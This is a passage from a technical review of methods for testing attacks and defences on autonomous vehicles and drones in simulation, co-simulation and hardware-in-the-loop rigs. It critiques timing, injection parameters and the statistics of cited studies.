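Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car drives at 10 m/s and its control loop needs a new command every 50 ms. A learned defence takes 100 ms to examine each image before the car acts on it, and raises an alarm after three suspicious images in a row. The attack begins at time zero, and every image from then on looks suspicious. With the free-running clock, the defence skips any image that arrives while it is busy and takes the newest one when it finishes.

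| | Lockstep | Free-running clock |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | Taken at 0, 50 and 100 ms | Taken at 0, 100 and 200 ms |
| Age of the image behind the current command | 0 to 50 ms | 100 to 200 ms |
| Alarm | 100 ms after onset | 300 ms after onset |
| Distance travelled before the alarm | 1 m | 3 m |
| Real time needed for one simulated second | At least 2 s | 1 s |

In lockstep, the defence appears to respond instantly, and the only sign that it can't keep up with the control loop is that the test takes twice as long to run. With a free-running clock, the delay is included in the results and triples the time to the alarm. The result would be even worse if the defence processed every image in order, because images would arrive twice as fast as it could process them. After 10 seconds, the car would be acting on an image about five seconds old.

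A free-running clock doesn't necessarily give the right delay either. The delay depends on how fast the model runs on the evaluator's computer, which may be faster than the car's or busy drawing the scene. It also depends on the simulation's speed. If a crowded street slows the simulator to half of real speed, 100 ms of computing takes up only 50 ms of simulated time, and the model looks twice as fast as it is.

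A better approach is to keep lockstep and add the delay deliberately. The evaluator first measures how long the model takes on the robot's own computer. In this example, they would then give the model every second image and delay each result by 100 simulated milliseconds. This reproduces the free-running column of the table in every run.

A constant simulated delay leaves out jitter, the irregular variation in timing that real delays have. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical VLA model that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, possibly because the simulator's clock had no jitter. Measuring jitter requires the real device in the loop.

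### Joining several simulators

A driving simulator contains no detailed model of a steering sensor's electronics or of a radio network. Researchers who need such models connect several specialised simulators, which is called co-simulation. For example, CARLA can run in step with SUMO or PTV-Vissim, which simulate road traffic.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for packaging a model so that other programs can run it. A coordinating program gives each model its inputs, advances it by a time step such as 10 ms, reads its outputs and passes them to the other models. A model's inner workings can stay hidden, so a manufacturer can share a model of a brake without revealing the design.

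HELICS, software that US national laboratories developed mainly to study power grids, couples simulators that each run as a separate program. It lets a simulator advance to the next moment at which it has something to compute only once no other simulator can still send it data from an earlier moment. This method suits communication networks, where messages arrive at irregular times.

Errors arise because each simulator works with old values between exchanges. Suppose a model of a steering sensor runs in steps of 1 ms but exchanges data with the vehicle simulator only every 50 ms. A burst of interference that lasts 10 ms has a one-in-five chance of coinciding with an exchange. If it does, the vehicle simulator uses the false value for 50 ms, five times as long as the burst lasted; otherwise the burst has no effect on the simulated vehicle. The average effect over many runs may therefore look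 right even though every run is wrong.

Exchanges also add delay to the control loop. If a car weaves from side to side twice a second, each cycle takes 500 ms, and a delay of 50 ms makes every steering correction a tenth of a cycle late. Corrections that are too late push the car further in the direction it is already moving. A badly coupled simulation can therefore make a car weave with no attacker present, or make an attack look worse than it is. To check for this, an evaluator can halve the exchange interval and rerun the test. If the results change much, the coupling is responsible for part of them.

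Programs without a common clock can drift out of sync. In the forum post *Synchronize Simulink node with PX4 SITL*, a user reports that a control model connected to PX4 and Gazebo lost synchronisation after a few steps when it ran at more than 50 updates a second. This is one person's experience with older software. A detector that compares predictions with sensor readings could easily mistake such drift for an attack.

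### Interference on a steering sensor

Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software to Low-Level Sensor Cyber Attacks*, used co-simulation to find out how electromagnetic interference with a single steering-angle sensor affects a whole self-driving system. They simulated the sensor and steering control in MATLAB, a program for mathematical modelling, and the vehicle and its surroundings in CARLA. Autoware, an open-source driving program, drove the simulated vehicle. The software and the steering model matched those of a real driverless vehicle.

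In Roberts's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, the attack added noise of four strengths, from 0.01 to 0.2, to the sensor signal. It lasted while the vehicle covered 10 m, or 20 m in some tests on a straight road. In the threat model, the attacker can place a device near the sensor but does not know its exact voltages. Roberts did not interfere with a real sensor and relied on earlier hardware experiments for the claim that such interference is possible, so the results show what the noise would do once it reached the signal.

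There were 19 combinations of manoeuvre, noise and attack length, including those without an attack. Roberts reports 100 runs of each, or about 1,900 in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the vehicle failed to complete its route.

| Noise strength | Straight road, 10 m | Straight road, 20 m | Overtaking, 10 m | Intersection, 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
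| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 34% | 29% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% | 33% | 25% |

The noise made the steering controller react to errors that did not exist, and the vehicle swung from side to side. Autoware finds its position by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. This matching then began to fail, so the estimated position jumped and the planner chose new paths based on false positions. Under the strongest noise, the overtaking vehicle lost track of its position in 28% of runs, drove onto the sidewalk in 23% and hit another vehicle in 7%. On the straight road, the vehicle's largest sideways deviation grew from 0.1 m without an attack to more than 8 m.

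Neither simulator could have shown this alone. The MATLAB model has no map or planner, and a test of Autoware without the steering model would have missed the false corrections that started the problem. Failures also depended on the manoeuvre. The weakest noise caused none on the straight road, so an evaluator who tested only that road would have judged it harmless.

Small differences between these results could easily be due to chance. As the noise increased, collisions while overtaking occurred in 3%, 3%, 2% and 7% of runs, and the first three figures are too close to tell apart with 100 runs each. The straight-road tests may also have used fewer runs than reported, because every percentage in their safety results is even. That is very unlikely with 100 runs per setting and suggests that there were 50. Even with 50 runs, chance cannot explain a rise from no failures to 42%.

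Anyone who repeats the study would also need to know how often MATLAB and CARLA exchanged data. Noise can change much faster than a driving simulator updates, so the exchange interval affects how much of it reaches the wheels. Changing the interval could change the failure rate even at the same noise strength.

### Which simulators are still maintained

Several simulators used in published security studies no longer receive updates. LG stopped active development of its SVL driving simulator at the start of 2022. In the same year, Microsoft announced that it would archive the original AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. Its successor, Project AirSim, is now hosted outside Microsoft. Old results from these tools remain useful, but new studies that depend on them may become impossible to repeat as operating systems and graphics drivers change.

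Support for Gazebo Classic ended in January 2025. PX4's *Gazebo Classic Simulation* still allows it on Ubuntu Linux 22.04 for the few cases that the new Gazebo does not yet cover, but PX4 elsewhere lists the new Gazebo as the only supported version from Ubuntu 22.04 onwards. The new Gazebo is actively maintained, and PX4 supports its Harmonic, Ionic and Jetty versions on Ubuntu 24.04. In older papers, "Gazebo" usually means Gazebo Classic, and the current Gazebo used to be called Ignition.

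CARLA is also actively maintained. Its older 0.9 versions, which use Unreal Engine 4, received a release as recently as September 2025. MattRoweEAIF (2024) announced the move to Unreal Engine 5.5 in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, and CARLA's current documentation describes version 1.0 on Unreal Engine 5.8. In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), the company behind Autoware, announced that it had contributed to built-in Autoware support in CARLA 1.0. A team repeating the steering-sensor study now could therefore connect CARLA and Autoware more directly.

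The change of engine matters for attacks on cameras because a printed pattern that fools a detector under one renderer may not fool it under another. CARLA 1.0 can also produce images with NVIDIA's NuRec and Cosmos instead of Unreal Engine, so describing such an experiment as "tested in CARLA" is too vague without the version and renderer.

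## How attacks are injected into a test

A simulator that runs a vehicle's software in a closed loop has no built-in attacker, so the evaluator has to add a test harness that alters the scene, the sensor data or the software during the run. The harness usually reproduces only the effect of an attack, such as a blurred image or a shifted position, not the equipment that would cause it.

### The interfaces of PASS

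PASS, the platform Shen and colleagues used for their stop-sign attacks, is a useful example because its interfaces match the attacker's three points of entry. It has six modules. One runs the driving software, either a full program such as Apollo or a simpler pipeline whose components the user picks in a configuration file. The plant module simulates the car and its surroundings, and a bridge module connects it to the driving software. Two more modules contain the attack plugins and the defence plugins, and the last calculates metrics. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022) count five modules in *PASS* because they group all plugins into one.

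The physical-world interface loads an object into the simulated scene at any chosen position. To test a printed pattern on a stop sign, the evaluator supplies the image and its location. The simulator then redraws the pattern as the car approaches and its distance and angle change, so the attack has to work from a moving viewpoint. The result still depends on how the simulator draws surfaces, as the T-shirt pattern in CARLA showed.

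To inject an attack at the sensor interface, testers place a function in the bridge that processes each sensor message before the driving software receives it, a technique called function hooking. The function might shift a satellite position, add points to a LiDAR scan or blur an image. The attack's realism depends on the rule the function applies. Researchers have modeled LiDAR spoofing as a number of false points that an attacker can add to a scan, and satellite spoofing as the ability to set any position. The satellite rule gives the attacker too much freedom, since a real receiver may reject a sudden jump. Shen and colleagues recommend publishing such rules as code so that other groups can repeat an attack without its hardware. In their survey, only one of the 12 sensor-attack papers from security conferences had released its attack code.

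The cyber-layer interface lets an evaluator replace a component of the driving software or add a new one. The evaluator can swap the object detector for a version trained to fail when a trigger appears, or add a program that sends false messages to the planner. Defences use the same interfaces. For example, a program that compares camera and LiDAR readings can be added as an extra component. The evaluator must make sure the attack alters the data before the defence inspects it.

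Some studies leave the camera images unchanged and inject errors into the perception model's outputs. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) changes the distance to the car ahead and the curvature the car should follow. For example, it changes the curvature by 3% when the car crosses a simulated patch on the road. The study bases the size of these errors on earlier attack experiments. This method is quick and doesn't depend on the simulator's graphics, but it assumes that the attack succeeds. It also can't test a defence that looks for tampering in the images, because the images aren't altered.

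### The parameters of an injection

An injection has six parameters. The target is the signal or object that the harness changes, and the size is how large the change is. The shape is how the change behaves over time, such as a constant offset, a slow drift or random noise. The onset is when the change begins, and the duration is how long it lasts. Repetition is how often the attack recurs within a run and how many runs the evaluator makes with each setting.

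Recent tools specify most details of an injected fault explicitly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) records each fault's type, activation condition, duration and severity, along with the hazard it should cause. Naming the hazard in advance makes it harder to count some other mishap as a success. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a toolkit with four severity levels, from mild to extreme. It applies faults in bursts of consecutive frames and can leave clean frames before and after each burst. The clean frames before a burst show how often a detector raises false alarms, and those after it show whether the detector returns to normal.

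Attack tests need repeated runs because a single run can be misleading. Sahu and colleagues attacked two driving models in CARLA on one 1.1 km route, disturbing every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table gives the results for Transfuser, one of the two models. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100.

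| Attack on the camera images | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Ghost objects, weaker version | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Coloured stripes, medium strength | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 |

Blur did more harm the more often it occurred, but the other two attacks did not. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important in the scene. Chance probably also contributed. A car that completes the route scores 60 with one vehicle collision and 21.6 with three (100 × 0.6³). An average over several runs would rarely land on these values, so each score probably comes from a single run, where one more collision cuts the score by 40%. The other model, Interfuser, scored 74.2 without an attack and 100 under some of the attacks, because it drove so cautiously in the clean run that it ran out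 of time.

By comparison, the driver-assistance study ran each of its 36 combinations of fault, starting position and scenario ten times, for 360 runs.

### Why the onset has to vary

*LAST-V2X* (2026) describes a fault whose danger depends only on when it starts. Some traffic lights broadcast their current colour to nearby cars by radio. The test freezes this broadcast, so the car keeps receiving the message sent when the fault began. If the freeze starts at least three seconds before the light turns amber, the broadcast is stuck on green. If it starts when the light turns red, the broadcast is stuck on amber, and the car typically stops safely. An evaluator who tested only the later start could conclude that the car copes well with frozen broadcasts.

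Two cars that drive differently will be in different places after 12 seconds, so *LAST-V2X* times the fault relative to an event in the run instead of the clock. The event might be the traffic light changing or the car reaching the point where it must decide whether to stop. The fault is active from *t* + *o* to *t* + *o* + *τ*, where *t* is the time of the event, *o* is an offset that can be negative, and *τ* is the duration. A search varies the offset in steps of 2.5 seconds, up to 10 seconds either side of the event, and tries durations of 2, 5 and 10 seconds and a fault that lasts until the end of the run.

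The log should also contain the attack's actual start time, which can differ from the planned one. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), a test plan sets the period in which each simulated attacker is active, but an attack takes effect only when its conditions are met. If the first false message goes out four seconds into that period, a detector that responds immediately will appear to have taken four seconds. The evaluator should record the simulated time of the first altered message and the vehicle's position and speed at that moment.

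### A drone with one false position reading

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence for drones in simulation and then on a real drone. The filter relies on a mathematical model of the drone's motion rather than a learned one, but the same protocol would work for a learned defence.

The simulated drone flew in Gazebo under PX4. It repeatedly visited the four corners of a square, each 5.7 m from the centre along both axes, and had to stay within 6 m. It received eight readings, two each of its position and speed along each axis. The attack altered one of the two x-axis position readings. Tan and colleagues made the change after PX4's state estimator, which combines the raw sensor data into one estimate of position and speed. An attack on the sensor would first have had to pass through the estimator, which might have weakened it.

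Each test had three phases. In phase 1 the drone flew without an attack, protected by an ordinary safety filter that assumes its readings are correct. In phase 2 the attack began. In phase 3 the attack continued and the secure filter took over.

The secure filter assumes that at most one of the eight readings is false, but not which one. It leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the drone's recent commands and the other seven readings fit a single path, allowing for some noise. Every group that passes this check yields a plausible state, meaning a position and speed the drone might really have. Like other safety filters, it then changes the controller's intended command *u*_nom as little as possible, but the new command *u* has to be safe for all the plausible states:

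minimise ‖*u* − *u*_nom‖², subject to *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) · *h*(current state)

Here *h* is the distance to the boundary and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.1, for example, a drone 2 m from the boundary must still be at least 1.8 m away at the next step, 0.05 seconds later. The filter adds a margin for noise. If no command satisfies the condition, the drone receives a command to stop moving.

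The table shows the phase 2 results under the ordinary filter. The real drone flew in a smaller area, with corners at 2.8 m and a boundary at 3 m.

| Change to one position reading | Simulated drone, 6 m boundary | Real drone, 3 m boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: always the same value | 2 m: left the safe area | 2.5 m: left the safe area |
| Noise: random error, by standard deviation | 0.5 m: stayed inside | 0.75 m: stayed inside |
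| Scale: true position times a factor | 0.2: left the safe area | 0.25: left the safe area |
| Shift: fixed amount added | 0.5 m: stayed inside | 1.5 m: left the safe area |

The constant and scaled readings are dangerous because they can make a drone at the edge of the square appear to be well inside it. With a factor of 0.2, for example, a drone 6 m from the centre appears to be only 1.2 m away from it. In simulation, the secure filter brought the drone back into the safe area in both cases, and the drone resumed its circuit while the attack continued.

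The real drone behaved like the simulated one except under the shift. The real test used a shift three times as large in an area half as wide, so the shift was about 4% of the area's width in simulation and 25% in the real flight. The different result therefore doesn't show that the simulator was wrong. A matched test would have used the same percentage in both.

The secure filter also kept the real drone safe under the shift, but the drone stayed further from the boundary on one side. The two position readings differ by a steady 1.5 m, and each is consistent with the measured speeds, so the filter cannot identify the false one and has to keep both possible positions inside the boundary. When the drone is 1.5 m to the right of the centre, the false reading puts it at the 3 m boundary. By this reasoning, the drone could no longer reach the two corners on that side, so it could not complete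 that part of its mission.

Three features of the protocol limit the conclusions. The secure filter switched on only after the attack had begun, so the flights show that it can return a drone to safety but not that it would have kept the drone safe from the start. Tan and colleagues do not report how many flights they made in each case or where the drone was when the attack began, although PX4 flights can differ considerably between runs of the same test. On the real drone, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. Two separate sets of sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, which would make the filter's task harder.

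### Choosing a tool

PASS is one of several tools for injecting attacks in simulation. VALU3S's *Simulation-based Attack Injection at System-level*, a method description from a European project on testing automated systems, notes that simulated injection works before any hardware exists but cannot evaluate the physical system. Its example attacks the radio messages between vehicles, using the traffic simulator SUMO and the vehicle-network simulator Veins. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* also covers this kind of communication and provides 76 ready-made attack profiles. Some of these create a ghost vehicle that exists only in its radio messages, not in SUMO's traffic. The false messages travel through the same simulated network as real ones.

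*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader platform for CARLA, with 23 attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that put camouflage patterns on simulated objects. The platform can also connect to real vehicles, including several commercial models. The three-page description contains no test results, so it doesn't show how well the attacks work on the platform.

Scenario generators search for difficult driving conditions. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) call the method in *ANTI-CARLA* adversarial testing, but their experiments have no attacker. Their tool varies cloud, rain, time of day and traffic to find combinations in which the car crashes, breaks a rule or fails to finish. They tested a driving model that had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark, using 100 scenes in each of two simulated towns. When the tool picked conditions at random, the model failed in 17%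 of scenes in one town and 13% in the other. When it searched near conditions that had already caused trouble, the failure rates rose to 27% and 21%. The higher rates result from a better search and are a poor guide to how often the car would fail in ordinary driving. A security evaluator can still use such a generator to find scenes in which to stage an attack.

Fault injection imitates accidental failures. *AVFI* (2019), an early tool for CARLA, corrupts sensor measurements, flips bits in the hardware, and delays, drops or reorders messages. *FaultGene* (2026) injects similar faults on a hardware-in-the-loop rig and also simulates misaligned sensors. Several tools inject both faults and attacks, including *ComFASE* (2022), which targets messages between automated vehicles. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) reports that faults and attacks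 each severely endangered the same driving agent.

An attack can be injected in the same way as a fault, since a frozen message looks the same whether a bug or an attacker caused it. But an attacker can choose, among other things, when the message freezes. Suppose that a frozen traffic-light broadcast is dangerous at only two of nine possible onset times. A fault with random timing would be harmless seven times out of nine, but an attacker who has watched the junction could always pick a dangerous onset. Engineers can estimate the risk from random faults by multiplying the share that are harmful by how often the faults occur. Attacks have no comparable rate, so the evaluator has to search for the worst case as well as report the average.

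The sensor-fault toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame. This suits independent breakdowns, but an attacker might disturb the camera and the LiDAR together to defeat a defence that compares them. An attacker can also create a ghost vehicle that reports a believable position and speed from one message to the next, which a random fault is unlikely to produce.

### Attackers who know the defence

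The adversary's most important advantage is knowledge of the defence, which an adaptive attack uses to target an assumption the defence relies on. The 2.9 m shift in the invented stop-line example was such an attack. A test of the same alarm with a 5 m shift would have given a detection rate of 100%. The 5 m test may still be valid if the threat model assumes the attacker doesn't know the threshold, but it can't support a general claim that the system is secure.

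In 2022, Shen and colleagues found three adaptive tests among eight defence papers, and the tests varied in strength. Nassi and colleagues applied existing attacks to their own defence model and found it hard to evade. Liu and colleagues, whose defence compares camera and LiDAR detections, attacked both sensors at once, and the defence still worked. Sun and colleagues designed attacks against the LiDAR shadow patterns that their two defences rely on, but broke neither. The last two results are more informative than the first because the attacks directly targeted the defences' assumptions. But in all three cases the people who built the defence also tested it, so they had less reason than an outsider to keep trying to break it.

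Not all recent papers test adaptive attacks. Sahu and colleagues (2026) report that their detector, AD², classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but they assumed attackers who did not know about it. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. This argument is reasonable for the blur and the coloured stripes, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally to the images. Sahu and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, which is a good reason to try the same with AD².

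Tan and colleagues give a mathematical proof that covers any false values in one of the eight readings, including values chosen by someone who knows the filter, as long as a safe command always exists. The proof is stronger than a test against a few adaptive attacks, but it holds only under its assumptions. The four changes they tested in flight were fixed in advance and did not target the filter. An adaptive test could check whether falsifying two readings defeats the filter, and whether an attacker can stop the mission without any safety violation. The attacker might do this by forcing the drone to hover or by confining it to one side of its area, as the steady shift appears to have done.

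These two studies can't show how common adaptive testing has become since 2022. To test adaptively, an evaluator needs to give the attack plugin the defence's design, and preferably its live output, then tune the attack until it stops improving. The evaluator should also report how much tuning they did, because an attack that fails after ten attempts is weaker evidence of security than one that fails after ten thousand. For some simple detectors, evaluators can skip the search by calculating the worst case over all undetected attacks.

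Another option is to invite outsiders to design the attacks. Hu and colleagues used PASS to run two hacking contests in 2020 and 2021, for more than 100 teams in total. In one challenge, teams designed a pattern for the side of a truck that would make a self-driving car crash into it. One pattern hid the truck from the detector more than 60% of the time but failed because the tracker kept following the truck when the detector missed it. A few teams caused a collision by hiding the truck for many consecutive frames. The same format could test a learned defence against people trying to beat it.

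## Hardware-in-the-loop rigs and physical testbeds

Most of the attacks described so far ran against software on an ordinary computer, which is usually faster than the one inside a vehicle. A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig uses the vehicle's real controller and simulates only the physical system it controls. The controller runs on its own clock, and the evaluator can't pause it between simulation steps as a lockstep simulator pauses software, so the simulation has to run in real time.

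### The parts of a rig

A hardware-in-the-loop rig for a drone's flight controller, for example, contains the actual circuit board running the actual autopilot program. In flight, the board would receive signals from a gyroscope, a satellite receiver and perhaps a camera, and send signals to the motors.

On the rig, signal interfaces replace the sensors and motors. One turns the simulator's numbers into the voltages or digital messages that real sensors would produce, and another measures the board's motor signals and turns them back into numbers. Cameras are harder to replace. The evaluator can feed finished images into the board's camera port, which leaves out the lens and exposure control, or point the real camera at a screen, which includes them but adds flicker and limits brightness.

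The plant model takes the motor signals, computes how the drone moves and produces the next sensor values. It can use the same equations as a software-in-the-loop (SIL) simulator, but it has to finish every step on time.

The attack point is the place where the evaluator alters the loop. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) distinguishes three: an attacker can change a sensor reading before it reaches the controller, change a command before it takes effect, or compromise the controller itself. On a rig, the evaluator can conveniently alter readings and commands at the interfaces, because both pass through them. To imitate a compromised controller, the evaluator has to change the software on the board, and the attack code then uses some of the board's computing time.

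The last part is the logger. Urbina and colleagues write *z* for the true value of a measurement, *y* for the value the controller receives, *u* for the controller's command, and *v* for the command that takes effect. Without an attack, *y* = *z* and *v* = *u*. A logger that records all four shows when an attack began and how large it was. On a real road, the evaluator needs extra instruments to measure *z*. All timestamps should come from one clock, because a small difference between two clocks could be mistaken for a detection latency of a few milliseconds.

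### When the plant model is late

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board reads its gyroscope every millisecond and the plant model normally takes 0.6 ms to compute each new value. When the drone touches the ground, the contact forces take longer to compute, and one step takes 1.6 ms. At the board's next reading, the interface has no new value to send and typically repeats the old one. Depending on its settings, the simulator then runs the next few steps in quick succession to catch up, skips a step or stops the run.

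Engineers call this kind of missed deadline an overrun. Several overruns in a row can look like an attack. Real gyroscope readings always contain some noise, so a detector may mistake a run of identical values for a frozen sensor and raise a false alarm.

The effect is worse if the simulator never catches up. If every 1 ms step takes 1.25 ms to compute, the simulated drone moves at 80% of real speed. A drone turning at a steady 50 degrees per simulated second then turns only 40 degrees per real second. The gyroscope still reads 50 degrees per second, so each real second the board calculates a turn of 50 degrees while the simulated compass shows 40. The gap grows by 10 degrees every second, and a detector that compares the two sensors would report tampering.

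The logger should therefore count overruns, and the evaluator should repeat any run in which the plant model was late. If the controller misses a deadline, the evaluator should keep the run and include the miss in the results, because the same board might miss deadlines in flight.

Simulating electric motors requires especially short time steps. *Real-time Simulation of Electric Vehicle Powertrain* (Yang, Guo and Ye) describes a testbed for an electric car with one motor on each axle. An inverter feeds each motor by switching the battery current on and off. Such circuits switch 10,000 to 200,000 times a second, so one cycle can be as short as 5 µs. The testbed simulates the inverter and front motor in 0.5 µs steps on an FPGA, a configurable chip that can do many parts of a calculation at once. This model takes 100,000 steps during one 0.05-second CARLA tick.

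The simulated car followed a standard driving cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds. At 108 seconds, the attack began feeding false values into one of the front motor's current sensors. This disabled the motor's current controller and severely distorted the current in all three phases. A driving simulator that does not model the motor's electronics could not show these effects. Yang and colleagues show only the currents under attack, not the car's speed, so the test demonstrates the rig but does not measure the danger to the car.

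Their controller was also a model. They built it in Simulink, a companion program to MATLAB, and ran it every 25 µs on the simulator's own processor. The modular design would let a user connect a real controller instead, but they report no tests with one. Readers of any HIL study should check which parts were real in the runs that produced the results.

### What a real computer adds

The computer on a small robot has to process images, run learned models and control the motors at the same time. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured how attacks affect such a computer. They used small cars that follow a road with one camera and a learned model, and took their main measurements on a car with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots. To drive properly, the car has to process each image within 33 ms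 and react within 100 ms.

Every run lasted 13 seconds. In the attack runs, 5 seconds of normal driving came before 8 seconds of attack. The normal driving gives each of these runs its own baseline, with the same battery charge, lighting and temperature. But the car is on a different stretch of track when the attack begins, and a bend changes the steering even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made ten runs with no attack, in addition to ten for each version of an attack.

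The tests covered five classes of attack. FGSM and PGD calculate small changes to an image that mislead a model, FGSM in one step and PGD in several (ten here). A man-in-the-middle attack alters data as it passes between the car's programs, and a denial-of-service attack delays or drops images. In the phantom attack, a projector casts false lane lines on the road. The table shows the average results for seven of the eight versions. The steering figure is the average difference from normal steering, on the car's own scale.

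| Attack | Steering difference | Processing time per image | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Steering command replaced | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Image replaced by a synthetic one | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Images delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Images dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
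| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

PGD made processing about 35 times slower. In Nguyen and colleagues' logs, three frames recorded with the attack off took 17 to 22 ms each, so an attacked frame would have taken more than half a second. At 1 to 2 m/s, the car would travel at least half a metre in that time. A lockstep simulation would have shown the steering error but not this delay.

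The slowdown comes from running the attack on the car's own computer, which fits the study's threat model, in which the attacker has already broken into the car's software. An attacker who prepares a printed pattern in advance would cause no such delay, and a detector that watches for overload would miss the pattern. To separate the effect of the slowdown from that of the altered image, an evaluator can run the attack on a second computer, or compute the altered image on the car but give the model the original. Nguyen and colleagues list sham attacks among their controls, but their results table has no row for them.

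Losing three quarters of the images barely changed the steering, but this result is reassuring only for a slow car on a simple track. A car that processes 5 images a second moves 40 cm between images at 2 m/s, whereas a road car at 20 m/s would move 4 m.

In the same log excerpt, the camera is specified to deliver 30 images a second, but the three consecutive frames are 54 and 62 ms apart, or about 17 a second. Three frames are too few to establish the car's normal rate, but a learned defence tuned for images 33 ms apart could behave differently on this car. The uneven spacing is an example of jitter, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the standard deviation of the intervals between frames. An evaluator can compute it from any log with timestamps.

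Some of Nguyen and colleagues' statistics are doubtful. The 95% confidence interval for the processing time with delayed images runs from −1,104% to +3,738%. This includes zero, yet the table marks the increase as highly significant, so at least one of these must be wrong. Replacing the steering command had the largest average effect, but its standard deviation, 0.708, was nearly as large as the average. They also measured the steering and not the car's path, so the results don't show how often the car left the road.

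Thermal throttling, in which an overheated chip slows itself down to cool off, may not appear in a short test. Nguyen and colleagues logged temperatures to detect it, but they acknowledge that 13 seconds is too short to show long-term effects. A learned defence that keeps up for 13 seconds may fall behind after 20 minutes in a closed case on a hot day, so an evaluator should run it for at least as long as a real mission.

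### An overhead that looked large

Timing measured in SIL can also make a defence look too slow. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) tests a program that checks messages in MAVLink, the protocol drones and their ground stations usually use to communicate. The program looks for messages that are valid in form but dangerous in context, such as an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. It uses fixed rules rather than a learned model, but the same measurement problem arises with learned defences.

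Amorim and colleagues ran ArduPilot and PX4 on a desktop computer, uploaded a 100-waypoint mission to each, and measured how long messages took over a loopback link, which a computer uses to send data to itself. Without the checker, messages took less than 30 µs, whereas a message between a real ground station and a drone typically takes 2 to 5 ms. The table shows the delay added by the checker as a share of each of these times.

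| | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message latency without the checker | 29.60 µs | 20.96 µs |
| Message latency with the checker | 56.74 µs | 57.70 µs |
| Added delay | 27.1 µs | 36.7 µs |
| Added delay relative to loopback | 92% | 175% |
| Added delay relative to a link of 2 to 5 ms | 0.5% to 1.4% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

Amorim and colleagues point out that the relative overhead would be smaller in real use. Their argument holds for the radio link, but the checker would also run more slowly on a drone's computer than on a desktop with a fast Intel processor. If it ran ten times slower, the added delay would be about 0.3 to 0.4 ms, or between 5% and 18% of the link's latency. That may still be acceptable for mission commands, but confirming it would require a measurement on the real board. The checker also used about 14 MB of extra memory, which could be significant on a small flight controller.

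In a second paper, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) moved the checker to an emulated ARM computer similar to those on many drones. An emulator executes the same instructions as the real chip but doesn't reproduce its speed, so this test doesn't show how fast the checker would run on a drone. Papers that report overhead should give the added delay in microseconds, the computer it was measured on and the latency of the real link, so that readers can work out the percentage overhead for their own vehicle.

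### Real networks of controllers

Many attacks pass through the network that connects a system's controllers. In *Evaluating the Effects of Cyber-Attacks on Cyber Physical Systems*, Potteiger, Emfinger and colleagues (2017) connected small embedded computers through a real, configurable network to a machine that simulates the physical system. They chose this design because testing on an actual railway or power grid would be too expensive and dangerous. They also argue that pure simulation poorly predicts how attacks such as message floods or injected code will affect a particular computer.

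One example is a railway junction with 24 components, including ten signals, six track switches and four radio stations. Each component ran on its own embedded computer, and a program called Train Director simulated the trains. In the first attack, a malicious node delayed all commands to two signals and one switch by 20 minutes. Four of the six trains arrived late. Trains 4 and 5 lost extra time because they had to follow train 2 through the affected section.

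The second test added an attack that disabled two more switches, which left trains 2 to 5 with no way to reach their destinations. The results chart still shows a finite delay for each because, as Potteiger and colleagues explain, the run ended after 200 minutes and the chart shows only the delay up to that point. A longer run would have produced larger delays for the same attack. An evaluator should count such trains as "never arrived" and leave them out of any average delay.

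The real network probably made little difference to these results, because a command that arrives 20 minutes late causes the same trouble whether a board takes 1 ms or 50 ms to forward it. SIL would probably have shown similar delays. The rig's advantage is in testing faster, platform-dependent attacks, but the paper doesn't compare the rig with a simulation on any of these. The log design is still worth copying. The software records the time of every message sent and received by default, so an evaluator can trace a delayed command from the operator to the signal.

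*HackCar* (Stabili, Valgimigli and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar network on a moving one-tenth-scale rally car. Its controllers exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared cable used in most cars. A small computer processes the LiDAR data and looks for obstacles, and a microcontroller of a type that carmakers use controls the motor, steering and brakes. The car also has one board for staging attacks and another for detecting them, so neither task takes computing time from the driving software.

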